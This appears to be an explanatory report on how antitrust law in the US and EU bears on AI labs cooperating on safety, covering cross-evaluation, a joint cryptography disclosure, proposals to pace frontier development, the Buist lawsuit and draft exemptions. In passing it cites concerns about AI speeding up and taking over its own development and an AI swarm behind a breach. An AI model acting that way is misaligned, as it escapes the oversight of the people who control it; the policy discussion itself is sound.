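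Rival labs have conflicts of interest when they test each other's models. A lab that finds a fault in a competitor's model may win some of the competitor's customers. When the testing is mutual, each lab also has a reason to be lenient, in the hope that the other will be lenient in return.

Labs risk exposing trade secrets whether a rival or an outside evaluator tests their models. A rival can use a secret at once, which is a good reason to let it test only released models. Outside evaluators don't sell models, but they may later work for a company that does. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded reviewers could take secrets to competitors, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The ideas under discussion included having lab staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two labs at once. Two people who knew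 about the talks said both labs had wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports.

Outside evaluators seem better than rival labs at finding out what is going on inside a lab, but rivals can contribute tests that nobody else has thought of. To combine the two, OpenAI could give its tests to outside evaluators working at Anthropic, who would run them on Anthropic's unreleased models without showing the models to OpenAI or the questions to Anthropic.

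### Direct talks and a joint statement

The labs also deal with each other directly. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Bloomberg's report appears in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane compared the talks to airlines' cooperation on safety and said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He didn't say what the companies had told each other or whether they had agreed on anything, and Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

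In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both labs plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early.

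They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also did not say whether either lab has seen the other's findings. The statement shows that they coordinated what they told the public, which they could have done without exchanging technical details.

Both companies had good reason to coordinate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing warnings from government and industry, during which cryptocurrency prices plunged. A panic about AI and encryption would have hurt both companies, whichever had caused it, and a joint statement was more likely to calm people than two that differed.

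Withholding the methods gives defenders time to replace the weak cryptography before attackers learn how to break it. It also keeps other labs from learning how the models made the discoveries. The dates would be of little use to an attacker, but they would show which lab was first.

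## Staying within antitrust law

In the United States, rival labs can share much of their safety work with little legal risk, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models could well be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law on agreements between competitors, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two main tests.

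### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. They apply the per se rule to a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, that are so often harmful that courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

Agreements to limit output usually fall under the per se rule too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause would look like such an agreement, because rival labs would be promising each other not to build or launch new models. A court might see the pause much as the students would see Brandenburger burning his cards, as shrinking the total at other people's expense.

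The labs would say that they were slowing down for safety. The Supreme Court heard a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and it argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse and more dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

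Congress had already chosen competition, so a defendant couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, a lab can argue that working with a rival leads to better or cheaper products. It would find it harder to defend the collaboration on the grounds that it protects people who never buy AI, even if they would suffer most from an accident. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. That is possible, but it would be risky for a lab to rely on it.

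### How carmakers' joint research went wrong

American carmakers began working together on pollution controls in the 1950s and shared their patents without charging each other. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest companies and their trade association, alleging that they had also agreed not to install the new equipment before a date they all accepted. Under such a deal, no company had to fear that a rival would sell a cleaner car first, or prove to regulators that one was possible. The companies settled that year through a consent decree, a court order they accepted without admitting wrongdoing. It barred them from conspiring to limit the development or installation of pollution controls, and restricted the technical information they could exchange.

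The European Commission dealt with a similar case in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. The Commission found that they could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but had avoided competing to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other joint work, such as standardising the filler neck of the tank.

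The carmakers held back equipment that protected people, whereas labs that slowed down would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. That gives the labs a better moral case, though after *Professional Engineers* it may not give them a better legal one. A shared safety standard could lead to something closer to the carmakers' conduct. If every lab knows its rivals will do exactly what the standard requires and no more, none has to compete on safety. A standard is much easier to defend if it sets a minimum and leaves each lab free to exceed it.

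### Which activities carry the most risk

These cases suggest a rough ranking of what labs do together:

| Activity | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Each lab decides alone, and anyone can use the results |
| Exchanging vulnerabilities | Low | It helps labs repair products without limiting what they sell |
| Cross-evaluation | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Early access shows a rival what is coming and perhaps when |
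| Common safety standards | Moderate | A standard can shut out smaller labs or discourage anyone from doing better |
| Agreeing release dates or pace | High | It looks like a limit on output |

The details of an activity can raise or lower its antitrust risk. Exchanging jailbreaks becomes much riskier if the people on the call also discuss prices or launch plans, so the Frontier Model Forum's limits on the use of shared information have legal value. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only released models in 2025, but each lab's need to protect its trade secrets could explain it just as well.

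Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs are told and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so the risk is low. If the labs sign a pact, they risk falling under the per se rule. A middle option is for each lab to contract separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible than a pact, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

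For labs to trust a pact, it needs firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, but these are also good evidence that an illegal agreement exists. A lab could sensibly refuse to join a vague pact because its rivals might cheat, or a precise one because it might be sued.

EU law would probably produce similar results. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that largely fits a pacing agreement. It also covers looser coordination that falls short of an agreement. There is no per se rule, so any agreement can in principle qualify for an exception. The labs would have to show that theirs promoted technical or economic progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricted no more than necessary and left real competition in place. An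 agreement to share vulnerabilities should meet these conditions easily, but a general slowdown would have difficulty, especially with the first.

### What protection labs already have

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Felstead explains that courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and that successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Joint safety testing could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause development.

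The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption might cover some warnings between labs, such as those about attempts to break into a model, but it is harder to apply to a warning that a model can help make a biological weapon. The law has also depended on short extensions, so a lab would want more durable legal protection for a permanent exchange. At the end of 2025 the law was due to expire on 30 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, although Felstead still described the exemption as in place that March.

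A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan. This would suit a detailed proposal such as a cross-testing contract. But the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can also sue.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several commenters asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

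### The dispute over pacing

By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm behind OpenAI's July breach could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

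Amodei's plan had three steps. First, labs would host outside evaluators, as Anthropic now does. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global arrangement. He admitted that some coordination in the second step was "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

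The requested permission to discuss safety would not necessarily allow labs to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. If the waiver came only from the Justice Department and the FTC, private plaintiffs could still sue.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. He could be right about the kind of safety work labs already share, but his claim would be much harder to defend if he meant an agreed slowdown.

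The request was poorly received in Washington. On 15 September Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. If the leading labs agreed only to slow themselves down, smaller rivals could catch up, so a pact would protect the leaders much better if regulation also held back everyone else.

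At a Senate hearing the same day, Republican senator Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". His colleague Ted Cruz accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly, according to Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*. The administration was still critical of the labs' request in October, calling it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

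On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it encouraged steps across the industry similar to embedded evaluators. A commitment each lab makes to the government raises fewer antitrust concerns than one labs make to each other. But the Accord is not a law, and informal government approval doesn't protect companies that then make a deal among themselves.

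By November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He described the second step of his plan as governments and industry working together to govern the pace, whereas in September he had written of companies coordinating. Anthropic also took some first steps on its own. Legislation and independent action are much safer legally, because a lab that obeys a law or acts alone isn't conspiring with its rivals.

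### Buist v. Anthropic

By then the September statements had led to a lawsuit. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

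The evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies only on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to go ahead anyway as evidence of intent.

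To win, the plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully reach the same view and act on it separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Public praise for an essay could be a promise to slow down if others do, or a call for someone to arrange a slowdown. Altman's remark is also ambiguous, because he spoke of beginning to provide "confidence" about safety and did not say that OpenAI would delay anything. OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for weeks helps the plaintiffs more because it shows contact, but they would still need to show that the talks covered the pace of development.

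The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement restrained trade unreasonably. If the court applied the per se rule, they would not have to prove the agreement's effects on the market. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

Finally, they have to show that the agreement cost them something, which means estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would otherwise have been. That will be difficult, but a small loss would add up. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each, a year's losses would come to $120 million, and triple damages to $360 million. (These figures are invented.)

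The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption. No court had tested any of the claims when Stan reported on the case two days after the filing. Even a weak case can make other labs more careful about what they say to each other and in public.

### Whether Congress should create an exemption

Felstead wants clearer protection for safety work but no general exemption. He argues that labs may avoid useful cooperation that courts would allow, because defending it could take years. He suggests a narrow exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, new guidance from the agencies, and an amendment to the joint research law that would permit restrictions on output when they demonstrably reduce risk. These restrictions would be temporary and open to review.

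On 23 July 2026, before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill of this kind, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Its stated purpose is to establish how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier-model risks. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill would also let companies coordinate limited delays or restrictions to deal with defined security risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse.

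Google supports the bill and, in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), praises the sharing of threat intelligence and work on standards. The provision on delays is more controversial, because it could protect part of what Amodei asked for. But the bill may not cover a general slowdown while safety research catches up, which is harder to justify than a short delay to fix a known danger.

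The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and its supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs filed their complaint.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Miller argues on more technical grounds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives labs more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests.

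The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful, perhaps through quick business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. But one respondent wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

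The panel's position works well for exchanging warnings and testing models. Labs already do both, and guidance could reassure their lawyers without encouraging a cartel. It works less well for agreements on the pace of development, because guidance from the agencies can't overturn *Professional Engineers* and wouldn't have stopped four subscribers from suing. If Congress wants a slowdown, it could exempt an agreement between the labs or limit the pace of development itself. Setting the limit by law seems better, because it could also bind labs that would never have joined an agreement, and the companies would not be deciding among themselves how much competition to give up.
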